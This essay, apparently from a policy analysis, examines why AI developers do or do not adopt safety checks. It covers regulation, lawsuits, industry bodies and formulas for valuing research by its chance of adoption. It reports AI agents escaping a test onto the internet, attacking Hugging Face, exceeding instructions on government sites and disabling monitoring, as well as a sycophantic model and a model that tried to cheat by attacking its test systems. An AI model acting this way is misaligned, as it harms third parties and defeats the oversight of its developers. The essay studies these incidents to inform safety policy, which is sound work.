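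Anthropic nevertheless trained another classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary coding and debugging more often. According to Fortune (2026), the government first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day after an absence of nearly three weeks.

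The June withdrawal shouldn't count as a voluntary response to a test, since Anthropic would have kept selling the model. It does show that an outsider's finding can take effect much faster when it reaches someone with the power to stop a product. If Anthropic is right about the evidence, the withdrawal also shows that someone with that power can stop a product for a poor reason.

### OpenAI's pauses

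OpenAI's first pause came after its own AI agents attacked another company in July 2026. During a test of two models' abilities, the agents escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They were looking for material that might help them complete the test, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). OpenAI immediately stopped some research. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it made its research systems more secure.

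A second problem came from the company's own tests. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that OpenAI was delaying Astra, a new model that had played no part in the attack, because early results suggested it might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in OpenAI's safety framework. A White House official said OpenAI had told the government voluntarily, so the government had not ordered the delay.

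OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both the attack and the Astra results as reasons for slowing down. By OpenAI's account, the two-week pause was already over, though some news reports that day described a new one. The company still had its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. It restarted that run on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

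OpenAI reports great cost and delays to its research but gives no total. Experts consulted by Fortune (2026) estimated that just investigating the attack took $4 million to $15 million in computing power, which is small for a company of OpenAI's size. OpenAI now also monitors all reinforcement learning and tool-using tests of its stronger models, which takes roughly 20% of the computing power involved. The delay to Astra is harder to value because OpenAI hadn't announced a release date, so outsiders can't tell how much earlier the model would have appeared.

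The company paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal websites over the summer, as Condon reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) attributes the pause more specifically to a research model that had used a configuration error to get limited internet access in September. Training had resumed by 24 October, after about four weeks. OpenAI expects to pause again as other problems emerge.

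OpenAI paused some of its most valuable work twice in three months, with no assurance that its rivals would do the same. These pauses are evidence against the view that competition makes it impossible for a company to stop alone. After the first pause, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the field needed shared standards but that the company would "act unilaterally in the meantime".

These cases are weaker evidence about what a company does after a bad test. Both of OpenAI's training pauses, and Anthropic's partial pause in September, followed something an AI had actually done, and an attack on another company is much harder to explain away than a worrying test score. Test results contributed to the August slowdown and the Astra delay, and were the reason for the restriction on Mythos Preview and for Anthropic's six-week delay that began in November. Those results mostly concerned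 dangerous abilities or weak protection against misuse. OpenAI's hold on its largest run comes closest to a pause over hidden misalignment, because the company wanted more evidence of alignment before continuing. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Altman had described OpenAI's unreleased models as showing "various degrees of misalignment". Even in that case, most of the work OpenAI describes was on security, where engineers know how to make improvements.

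### Releases that went ahead

OpenAI cleared Astra for release on 1 September, 25 days after announcing the delay. Further tests had confirmed the earlier findings, and Astra became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical. The framework allows the release of a Critical model if its safeguards reduce the risk enough, and OpenAI concluded that they did. Astra refused 91.5% of test requests for forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks and an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Sol tried this in 56% of the tests and Astra in none.

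These are large improvements, and OpenAI added other protections and limited access to the most advanced cyber functions. But OpenAI chose the tests, ran them and decided what counted as enough, all while rewriting the framework it was applying. The comparison also reflects badly on Sol, which was already on sale. OpenAI based the cheating test on the Hugging Face attack, so a test that might have warned it about Sol didn't exist until after the attack. OpenAI believes the safeguards on the public version would have prevented the attack.

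In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, although some of its own expert testers had said that the new version felt slightly off. Automated tests looked good and users who tried the new version liked it, so the testers' vague warning was easy to overrule. The updated model flattered people and encouraged bad ideas, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days after release. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admits that launching was the wrong call and that it had no test for flattery before release. The update had given users' thumbs-up ratings a larger role in training, so a form of human feedback, the field's most successful safety technique, probably helped cause the problem.

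Other developers have gone ahead without some of the relevant tests. The Future of Life Institute found that xAI had no results on whether its models can carry out AI research. It also advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model inside the company before, rather than after, its staff use it widely. Anthropic does hold a review first, but the one for Mythos Preview lasted a day. Late in its longer evaluation, when staff had already been using the model for some time, the company found mistakes that could have led it to underestimate the model's abilities. A check before public release would also have come too late for the Hugging Face attack, because one of the two models involved hadn't been released.

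## What could make developers run the checks without relying on goodwill?

Outsiders can use laws, lawsuits, industry bodies and public campaigns to press developers to run safety checks. How much this achieves depends on which of the five steps of adoption it changes. In the earlier example, a developer has a 20% chance of acting on a bad result and an 80% chance of completing each of the other steps, so all five steps succeed about 8% of the time. A law that guaranteed the first three steps (learning of the check, building it in and running it properly) would double that to 16%. Pressure that only raised the chance of acting on a bad result from 20% to 60% would triple the original 8% to about 25%.

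### Publishing a framework, following it and being stopped

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but it doesn't give anyone the power to stop a release.

Most duties in the act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), fall on companies that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Their frameworks must describe how they set danger thresholds, use outside assessors, and factor test results into decisions to release a model or use it extensively inside the company. With each new model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's emergency office summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months.

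The company still decides what to promise in its framework. If it promises little, it has little to comply with. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A law of this kind wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping its commitment to pause, which it did in public and with a long explanation.

Following the framework is nevertheless now a legal duty, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. In February, Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In September the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model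 releases* (Forlini, 2026). Such accusations would have been complaints about broken promises a few years ago, but they can now lead to a fine if the attorney general agrees with them.

SB 53 may affect the fourth step more through its protections for employees. Staff who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents can tell the attorney general about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and the developer can't punish them for it. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously, and must normally pass the reports to directors every quarter. A manager who wants to ignore a bad test result therefore has to consider that the directors or the attorney general might hear about it.

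The Hugging Face attack exposed a large gap in California's SB 53. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. Deception by a model counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the law did not cover the attack and that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote it, considers the omission a mistake. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened the bill before it passed. OpenAI had opposed the bill, but *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company asked the state to strengthen the law after the attack.

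New York came closer to regulating releases. The original version of its RAISE Act prohibited developers from deploying a model that could create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, from the law firm Morrison Foerster, doesn't list that ban among the amended act's duties. The remaining duties closely resemble California's, although developers have only 72 hours to report an incident. The amendment also cut the maximum fines by 90%. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

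New York will also have a new office with the power to make rules, which California lacks. The office can demand further reports and publications without waiting for the legislature, so it could ask for better evidence as tests improve.

The European Union has the strongest powers of the three. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and they can show compliance by following a code of practice published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must meet the act's requirements another way. Signatories promise to write and follow a framework, to give the regulator a report on each model, and to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. From August 2026, the act as adopted in 2024 lets the European Commission restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But companies don't need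 the Commission's approval before they put a model on sale, so they are the first to decide whether its risks are acceptable.

| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | AI Act and code (EU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Yes | Yes | Signatories give it to the regulator |
| Follow it | Yes | Yes | Yes, for signatories |
| Power to stop a release | None | None, only a $1,000 daily fine for operating without a required filing | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
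| Enforcer | Attorney general | Attorney general and a new state office | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide annual revenue, or €15 million if that is more |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 |

The hypothetical check costs $100 million but is worth only $50 million to the developer, so the expected penalty for skipping it must exceed $50 million to make it worth running. The fine for one California violation is far below that. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, the maximum European fine is $1.2 billion, and even a 10% chance of paying it has an expected cost of $120 million, which is enough.

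A 10% chance of the European fine would get the developer to run the check, but not to act on what it finds. In the same example, a repair costs $2 billion in delay, while releasing the faulty model costs the developer $1 billion in expected accidents. The developer would therefore release the model anyway unless the expected penalty exceeded $1 billion. The power to withdraw a model matters more once the check has found a fault, because the company can't treat a withdrawal as just another expense.

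Large firms consider more than the size of a fine. They employ lawyers to prevent violations, and most would rather not be the first to lose a case. So the American laws will probably make tests more regular and harder to drop quietly. They should have much less effect on whether a company releases a model, unless its own framework already requires it to hold the model back.

It is also unclear how long the state laws will last. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois as a third state with a law on advanced AI. But in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

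### When skipping a safeguard leads to court

On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, mainly under much older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed or ignored signs that they had escaped, and broke its own internal policies. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI says that the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major developer has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports.

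California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works. It also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged violations and each of two defendants to pay $2,500 per violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The fines could be trivial or enormous, depending on what the court counts as a violation. They would total about $400,000 if it counted each of the 80 or so times OpenAI admits losing control of its agents in testing, and $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers.

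Ordinary compensation would probably have cost OpenAI very little, because the attackers reached five customer datasets and Hugging Face found no other damage to customers' models or data. The state is suing over a danger to the public instead, which tests whether a developer can be made to pay heavily for skipping a safeguard even if nobody has been badly hurt. If the state wins, every developer will have a stronger reason to contain and monitor the models it tests. But a ruling could take years, and developers will have released many models by then.

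OpenAI faces at least eight other state lawsuits over its chatbot, Boone reports. Florida's lawsuit, filed in June, includes claims of negligence and strict liability, which can make a company owe damages even if it was careful. Florida also sued Sam Altman personally and is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). A threat to an executive's own money may influence a release decision more than a fine the company can easily pay.

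Lawsuits can also discourage a developer from looking for faults. Suppose an accident would cost the developer $5 billion, and a court would more than double that if the company had known about the fault. A faulty model has a 20% chance of causing an accident, so knowingly releasing one would cost more than $2 billion on average. The developer would instead repair it, at a cost of $2 billion in delay. Since 5% of models are faulty, checking every model and repairing the faulty ones would cost an average of $100 million per model. Releasing models unchecked would cost an average of $50 million per model in accidents, so the developer would be better off not checking, even if the check were free.

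The worry that liability encourages companies to stay ignorant is realistic. Bonta, the attorney general, supports the case against OpenAI partly with the company's own reports, including one that its agents had been able to disable monitoring. But the state also objects that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of about 80 incidents, so hiding the rest didn't protect the company either. In the example, the incentive to stay ignorant disappears if courts punish a company as severely for skipping a standard check as for ignoring the result. Liability therefore works better alongside a law that requires the check.

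In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, and it later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The commission can act against deceptive claims, so a company takes a legal risk if it advertises a safeguard it doesn't use. The company can reduce that risk by using the safeguard or by promising less. Companies that have already softened their commitments will presumably be tempted to promise less, but the inquiry hasn't yet shown which they will choose.

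### Testing by an industry body

In September 2026 Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a standards body that would test advanced models before release. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the talks to a July essay by Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind. He proposed a US-led body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. Elon Musk suggested that leading companies, including three or four Chinese ones, test each other's models.

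A shared body could help greatly with the early steps. It would know about new tests, have the resources to adapt them to each company's models, and have less reason than the developer to run them half-heartedly. Rivals testing each other's models would have even more reason to search hard for problems, but they might exaggerate what they found. Few companies would want to show a competitor an unreleased model.

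Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers alone can't change companies' behaviour. She would pair them with agreed ways of measuring risk, a channel for reporting failed checks to outsiders, and a duty to fix what the testers find. Without these, she warned, the tests may become a "checkbox exercise".

FINRA can fine or expel a broker, and federal law bars most brokers from dealing with the public unless they are members. Without a similar law, an AI body could only ask a company to wait, and the company could leave if it disliked the decision. The White House accord has the same weakness, since it obliges companies to hire auditors but not to obey them.

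Congress could require the checks by law. OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal that would require leading developers to let outside evaluators work inside their development process, though it would not necessarily give those evaluators a veto. In September 2026, opponents blocked a federal bill for mandatory reviews, so for now any body set up to enforce the checks would have only the powers its members consented to.

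Even a body without legal power might change some developers' decisions if it published failed checks. A company would find it harder to explain away a bad result that someone else had announced, and cautious customers would have a reason to wait. If only the company saw the result, the body would add little to the audits that developers already commission.

### What caged hens can teach

Campaigners have persuaded companies in other industries to make expensive changes without a law requiring them. Over about ten years, animal advocates won roughly 3,000 corporate policies on the treatment of farm animals, many of them promises to stop using eggs from caged hens. By 2023, almost 1,000 companies had kept that promise, 88% of those whose deadline had passed. These figures come from Lewis Bollard of Open Philanthropy, which funds such campaigns and so has an interest in their success.

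That is a much better record than most voluntary efforts in software or medicine. But food companies gave up little. They could find a new supplier within weeks or months and then pay somewhat more for one ingredient. A company will usually give in when a campaign threatens to cost it more than the change would, and a fairly small campaign can do that to a restaurant chain. An AI developer that holds back its best model may lose its position in the industry, and few campaigns can threaten a loss that large.

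Competition may also give campaigners more power. If a developer would lose billions from a few weeks' delay, it has a strong reason to avoid a dispute with valuable engineers that would delay its work. The farm campaigns mostly targeted the shops, restaurants and hotels that buy eggs, and relied on their demand to change what farmers did. AI campaigners could similarly ask banks and hospitals to buy only models that an outside body has tested. Agreeing to this would cost these buyers far less than agreeing to pause would cost a developer.

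Campaigners also need something definite to ask for. Companies readily say they care about animal welfare but are more reluctant to accept a standard that somebody can check. When campaigners didn't yet know which breeds of chicken were healthiest, they got companies to promise to use whichever breeds a named certifier approved after further research. An AI developer could likewise promise now to use future tests that an outside body approves. This would help new tests get adopted and might keep them in use under pressure. However, the 88% shouldn't be used as the chance that a developer would act on a bad result.

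### Poor tests, large firms and paperwork

A law that required particular tests could lock in bad ones. This would be a serious mistake for hidden misalignment, which nobody can yet test for reliably. SB 53 avoids the problem by letting each company choose its tests and requiring it to review its framework every year, but a company can therefore choose easy tests. From 2027, a state department will also recommend updates to the definitions of which models and companies the law covers.

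A broad standard doesn't go out of date as quickly, but it gives officials wide discretion. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that the attorney general would largely have decided what the original ban on "unreasonable risk" meant. The objection has some merit, since a company might learn only in court that its model was too dangerous. But American drug law also began with broad powers that officials only later made precise.

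Rules can protect large firms from new competitors, which may not be able to afford a compliance department. The revenue threshold in California and New York largely solves this problem for small companies, but it leaves a gap in coverage. A careless developer with $400 million in revenue and a very powerful model must publish some basic information and report incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. The risk of protecting large firms is greater with a standards body run by three market leaders, who could choose tests that suit their own models. Members from outside the industry would reduce that risk.

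If the current American laws fail, it will most likely be because companies file the paperwork without improving their checks. California and New York both accept a model's system card as its transparency report if the card contains the required information, which saves effort but also lets companies continue much as before. California can penalise false statements, but a true report can still rest on weak tests. Someone with enough expertise has to read the report, ask how the company ran the tests, and be able to demand more. New York's office might do this if it hires people with that expertise.

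Requiring developers to publish might by itself raise the chance that they act on a bad result from 20% to perhaps 25%, mainly because managers would have to explain themselves. An outside tester that announced failures might raise it to about a third, as might liability where the fault was clear and the law required the test. A competent regulator that could block a release might raise it well above half. These figures are guesses and are not based on data from AI.

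The power to stop releases is the strongest way to make developers run the checks, but it also does the most harm when the evidence is poor. The order that took Fable 5 off the market in June may have been an example of such harm. An authority with this power would need good tests even more than a developer does, because a company could not simply overrule the authority's mistakes.

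## How can the chance of adoption enter the value of an agenda?

A funder can include the chance of adoption by multiplying four numbers:

value = chance the research works × chance developers adopt it × coverage × share of risk removed where they use it

The result is the agenda's adoption-adjusted value, the share of total AI risk that a funder can expect the agenda to remove. The chance of adoption covers all five steps, including acting on a bad result, and assumes the research has worked.

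Suppose a funder is choosing between two invented agendas. Agenda A would produce the three-week test for hidden misalignment. It has a 30% chance of working and would remove 40% of the risk wherever developers used it, but the chance that they would adopt it is only 10%, mainly because they would have to hold back models that failed. Agenda B would improve training data. It has a 60% chance of working and a 70% chance of adoption, but would remove only 10% of the risk. If adoption means that every developer uses the method, coverage is 100%:

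A: 0.3 × 0.1 × 1 × 0.4 = 0.012

B: 0.6 × 0.7 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.042

B is worth three and a half times as much as A. A funder who left out adoption would get 0.12 for A and 0.06 for B, and would choose A. A is worth more than B only if A's chance of adoption is above 35% (0.042 ÷ 0.12). This threshold is often more useful than the values, because it's easier to judge whether a chance is above or below 35% than to say exactly what it is. If the agendas differ in cost, the funder should also divide each agenda's value by its cost. At $1 million for A and $4 million for B, A would remove slightly more risk per dollar.

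Coverage should be measured as a share of the risk rather than a share of developers. In the earlier example, four careful developers each carry a 2% risk and a careless one carries 20%. A check that only the careful ones use covers 80% of the developers but about 29% of the risk. In a weakest-link case, even 29% would be too high.

A whole safety plan, like the five steps of adoption, can fail because one part fails. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* lists eight conditions that must all hold for Google's April 2025 safety plan to succeed. The essay argues for plans with more than one way to succeed. Adoption can also happen in more than one way. If a developer has a 20% chance of adopting a test voluntarily and a regulator has an independent 30% chance of imposing it, the chance of adoption is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%. It could be as low as 30% if the same evidence would persuade both.

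### Why averages mislead

A funder can get the wrong answer by using an average for each term in the formula. Suppose a measure would prevent any catastrophe at a developer that used it, and two kinds of future are equally likely. In one, developers are careful, the risk of catastrophe is 10%, and the chance of adoption is 90%. In the other, developers are careless, the risk is 40%, and the chance of adoption is 10%.

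The average risk is 25% and the average chance of adoption is 50%, so multiplying the averages suggests that the measure prevents a catastrophe 12.5% of the time. The correct method is to multiply within each future and then add:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.065

Using the averages nearly doubles the estimate of the measure's value, because developers mostly adopt it in the futures with the least risk to prevent. If a funder wants a single figure for adoption, it should be 26% (0.065 ÷ 0.25), which weights each future by its risk.

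This can change which measure looks best. Suppose a cheaper, equally effective measure has a 40% chance of adoption in both futures. Its average chance of adoption is lower, but it would prevent a catastrophe 10% of the time. Raising adoption by ten percentage points among careless developers prevents a catastrophe four times as often as doing the same among careful ones.

The chance that research succeeds may also be related to the chance that its results are adopted. In farming, better results help a technology spread, because farmers mostly adopt what is profitable. With a test for hidden misalignment, better results could make adoption less likely, because more models would fail a more sensitive test, which would put a greater burden on the developer. The funder should therefore estimate the chance of adoption for the test that successful research would produce, rather than for the less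 sensitive version that exists today.

Values for separate agendas don't simply add up either. Dung and Mai found that several alignment techniques tend to fail under the same conditions, and the same companies may also refuse several techniques. Suppose two measures each halve the remaining risk from the developers who use them, and each is used by developers who account for half of the total risk. If different developers use each measure, the two remove 50% of the total risk. If the same developers use both, they remove 37.5%, because the other half of the risk is unaffected.

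### Use that would have happened anyway

The basic formula credits an agenda with all the use of its method, including use that would have happened without it. It also assumes that a method that doesn't work does no harm. A fuller version corrects both:

value = p × (a − a₀) × c × r − (1 − p) × f × c × h

Here p is the chance that the research works, a is the chance of adoption, c is the coverage and r is the share of risk removed. The chance that developers would have used an equally good method anyway is a₀. If the research produces a faulty method, f is the chance that developers still use it, and h is the increase in risk from trusting it, as a share of total risk.

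The chance that a method would have been used without the funder matters most for methods that improve a product, since developers have their own reasons to invent them. Suppose there is a 35% chance that developers would have made and used Agenda B's improvement to training data anyway. Subtracting this from B's chance of adoption halves its value, from 0.042 to 0.021. Few companies would invent Agenda A's test unprompted. If the chance of that is 1%, A's value falls only from 0.012 to 0.0108. Features that make a method easy to adopt also make it less likely that the method needed a grant.

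The correction should allow partial credit. If a grant brings a method into use two years early, the funder can count the benefit of those two years.

Economists have struggled with this problem in agriculture, where many programmes contribute to the same harvest. Alston and Pardey (1997) argue that the difficulty of attributing benefits to particular research has biased estimates of its returns. Alston, Norton and Pardey (1995), in *Science under Scarcity*, a handbook on evaluating agricultural research, warn that crediting public research with all growth in farm productivity would certainly overstate its benefits. They also note that scientists often mistakenly compare yields before and after a programme instead of yields with and without it. Similarly, an AI developer's models may become safer in the three years after a grant for many reasons, including the developer's own work.

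False reassurance can be much more damaging to Agenda A. The research has a 70% chance of failing, and it may fail unnoticed, producing a test that misaligned models pass. Developers might adopt such a test more readily than a good one, because it would rarely give them reason to delay anything. Suppose 30% would use it, and their misplaced confidence would raise the risk by 5% of the total, perhaps because staff skip other checks. The expected harm is 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 0.0105, which cancels nearly all of A's remaining 0.0108. These figures are invented, but the possibility of such harm is a good reason to pay somebody to attack a new test before developers rely on it.

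A funder can also allow for risk compensation. Under Gan's model, that would mean multiplying the benefit by about 0.7, though nobody has measured the real figure.

### How alignment researchers allow for adoption

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) makes competitiveness part of the definition of a good proposal. Hubinger points out that doing nothing is perfectly safe but doesn't reduce anyone else's risk. Two of the paper's four criteria concern safety. The goal used in training should be one people would want a model to pursue, and training should produce a model that actually pursues it. The other two concern competitiveness. A team with a reasonable lead should be able to use the training method without losing that lead (training competitiveness), and the finished system should be able to do the work people want from advanced AI (performance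 competitiveness).

One of the eleven proposals is to train a model to imitate a person who answers questions with the model's help, and then to repeat the process with the improved model. A person assisted by an earlier version periodically inspects the model for deception. Hubinger expects the training to be competitive for tasks such as general decision-making but not for fine motor control. Performance depends on whether people can always break hard problems into easier ones, which may not be possible when a problem requires sudden insight.

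Hubinger also notes that this proposal would fail on training competitiveness if models rarely passed the inspection, so the criterion covers failed inspections as well as the cost of inspecting. A cost matters only in comparison with the alternatives. Reinforcement learning in a complicated environment may be far more expensive than training on text, but if every powerful AI turns out to need it, rivals will have to pay for it too.

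The competitiveness criteria test whether a developer could adopt a method without falling behind competitors, not whether it would. OpenAI's watermark cost almost nothing to run, but OpenAI still didn't release it to the public. A funder can therefore assign a low chance of adoption to any proposal that fails either criterion, but still has to estimate the chance for a proposal that passes both.

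Greenblatt (2025) deals with willingness more directly, finding it helpful to plan somewhat separately for different levels of political will (Plans A to E) because the right response depends on how much AI companies, the US government and China are prepared to do. According to an AI-generated abstract of the post, Plan A needs strong international cooperation and provides ten years for safety work. Under Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Under Plan C, which the AI 2040 roadmap follows, the leading company has only its lead of some months. Plan D relies on a small team inside a company that otherwise has little interest, and under Plan E almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. The abstract puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E.

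These plans could replace the careful and careless futures in the calculation above. The funder would estimate how likely each plan is and how likely developers are to adopt the method under it, multiply within each plan, and add the results. If Plans A and E were equally likely, a measure with a 10% chance of use under Plan E would apply to slightly more risk (10% of 75%) than a measure that developers would certainly use under Plan A (all of 7%).

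That comparison probably overstates the measure's value under Plan E relative to Plan A. The 7% is presumably the risk left after ten years of work, so it already includes the benefit of many measures that developers would use under Plan A. A measure may also work worse when nobody has time to run it properly. The abstract recommends focusing on Plans C and D, where a company or a few of its employees can still do something, and on raising political will under Plan E.

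*Ten people on the inside* gives more detail about a situation like Plan D. Shlegeris distinguishes four levels of commitment. At the most careful level, a developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in their first year of use, or less than 5% if a model tries hard to get past the safeguards. The second level is a reasonable developer in a great hurry, and the third is an unreasonable one. At the last level, a developer is fighting for survival against an enemy and would see defeat and an AI takeover as equally bad.

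Shlegeris thinks that a safety measure at an unreasonable company where ten employees worry about misalignment must use little computing power, since the ten might get about 3% of the company's total. It must also be very easy for everyone else to comply with, because colleagues will undo anything that gets in their way. A complicated method can still qualify if one team handles all the complexity.

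Commenters thought this too optimistic. One started from 1% of the computing power, since ten people would be about 1% of a company's researchers, and lowered it to perhaps 0.3% because the company would value their work less than other people's. The same commenter doubted that any useful measure avoids making somebody's work harder, although monitoring the company's own use of AI after the fact might come close. Another had argued for the 3%, saying that some safety work is easy to justify to managers for other reasons.

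A funder can apply these limits to a real case. Suppose a company uses a third of its computing power to run models for customers. Anthropic's first weapons classifiers added about 24% to the computing power needed for that work, so they would use 8% of the company's total, far too much for the ten employees. If they added 1% instead, they would use about 0.3%, which is within Shlegeris's limit and roughly at the commenter's.

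Shlegeris also suggests that if the leading company is careless, responsible companies behind it should perhaps concentrate on safety research that the leader can import, rather than on making their own models safer. In the formula, this means judging coverage by where the danger is, so an agenda that suits only the researchers' own company may have little value if another company builds the dangerous model.

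### Adoption rates in agricultural research

Agricultural economists have included adoption in their estimates for decades. In the usual method, as Alston and colleagues describe it, an analyst first estimates how much a new crop or technique would cut farmers' costs if the research succeeded and the whole industry adopted the innovation. The analyst multiplies this by the chance of success and the likely rate of adoption, then reduces the result as the technology becomes less effective, for instance when a crop variety loses its resistance to a disease.

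The rate of adoption changes from year to year, up to a ceiling. Adoption seldom approaches 100% across a country, even where every farmer in one village has taken up the technology. Analysts often use an S-shaped curve:

adoption in year t = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−(α + βt)))

The constants α and β set where the curve starts and how steeply it rises. Three guesses determine the curve: the ceiling, the share of adopters in the first year, and the year when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

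Suppose adoption of a test for hidden misalignment starts at 1%, has a ceiling of 60% and reaches half that ceiling after three years. Then α is about −4.08 and β is about 1.36. Suppose also that the test loses 30% of its effectiveness each year as newer models become better at recognising it.

| Years after release | Developers using the test | Effectiveness left | Use × effectiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
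| 0 | 1% | 100% | 1% |
| 1 | 4% | 70% | 3% |
| 2 | 12% | 49% | 6% |
| 3 | 30% | 34% | 10% |
| 4 | 48% | 24% | 11% |
| 5 | 56% | 17% | 9% |

The last column never goes above 11%, although 60% of developers will eventually use the test. If the most dangerous models arrive two years after its release, the relevant figure is 6%. Timing is probably more important for AI than for wheat, because a farmer who adopts a new variety late still benefits from every later harvest. Work that makes a test quicker to adopt, or easier to update, can therefore be worth more than work that increases the share of developers who eventually use it.

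Alston and colleagues say that scientists can estimate what their research might achieve, but that extension workers, who advise farmers and have watched earlier technologies spread, are better placed to estimate adoption. For AI, the equivalent would be engineers who have tried to put safety methods into a developer's products. Analysts also have to define success, because some scientists take it to mean completing their trials, which may have no economic effect, and AI researchers could easily take it to mean publishing a paper.

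Results on farms are usually worse than results on experimental plots, so analysts scale the experimental gains down. Alston and colleagues think that reducing them by the full difference between farm and experimental yields would probably overcorrect. A misalignment test is likewise likely to work less well when busy staff run it before a launch than when its inventors run it.

They also think that formal estimates suit broad programmes better than individual projects. For small projects, the estimates are less reliable and may not be worth the effort of collecting, and detailed control can discourage researchers from following up unexpected ideas. A funder could therefore reasonably estimate adoption for a whole agenda on misalignment tests without requiring a percentage for every paper in it.

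### The RE-AIM framework in public health

Public health researchers had a related problem with programmes that did well in trials but had little effect on the population. *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (1999) proposed judging a programme on five dimensions, known as RE-AIM. Reach is the share of eligible people who take part, and effectiveness (originally efficacy) is what the programme does for them. Adoption is the share of clinics, schools or other settings that agree to offer it. Implementation is how faithfully their staff deliver it, and maintenance is how long its effects and use last.

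*Evaluating the impact of health promotion programs* (Glasgow, Klesges and colleagues, 2006) uses an invented example to show how adoption can reverse a ranking. A health department is choosing between two ways to help people stop smoking. A telephone programme reaches many smokers but helps each only a little, while group sessions with medication reach few but help them much more. The telephone programme scores 0.03 for its effect on individuals and the group sessions score 0.078, after adjusting for harmful effects and for groups of smokers who benefit less. But more clinics would offer the telephone programme, and they would deliver it more consistently, so it scores 0.22 on adoption and implementation combined, against 0.04 for the group sessions. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.0066 for the telephone programme, about twice as high as the 0.0031 for the group sessions.

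They admit that nobody can prove multiplying is better than adding or averaging. The case for multiplying is fairly strong in AI safety, at least when a method does nothing unless somebody uses it. Averaging the four numbers in the basic formula would give a perfect method that no developer adopts a score of 0.75, but its real value is zero. They also suggest plotting each dimension separately. A funder who sees only that two agendas both score 0.02 can't tell that one needs better research and the other needs a developer willing to use it.

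They also mention a hospital programme that was highly effective when a trained counsellor delivered it but not when respiratory therapists did. A count of the hospitals offering the programme would not have shown this difference. Similarly, a developer that runs a misalignment test badly may be counted as an adopter without becoming any safer.

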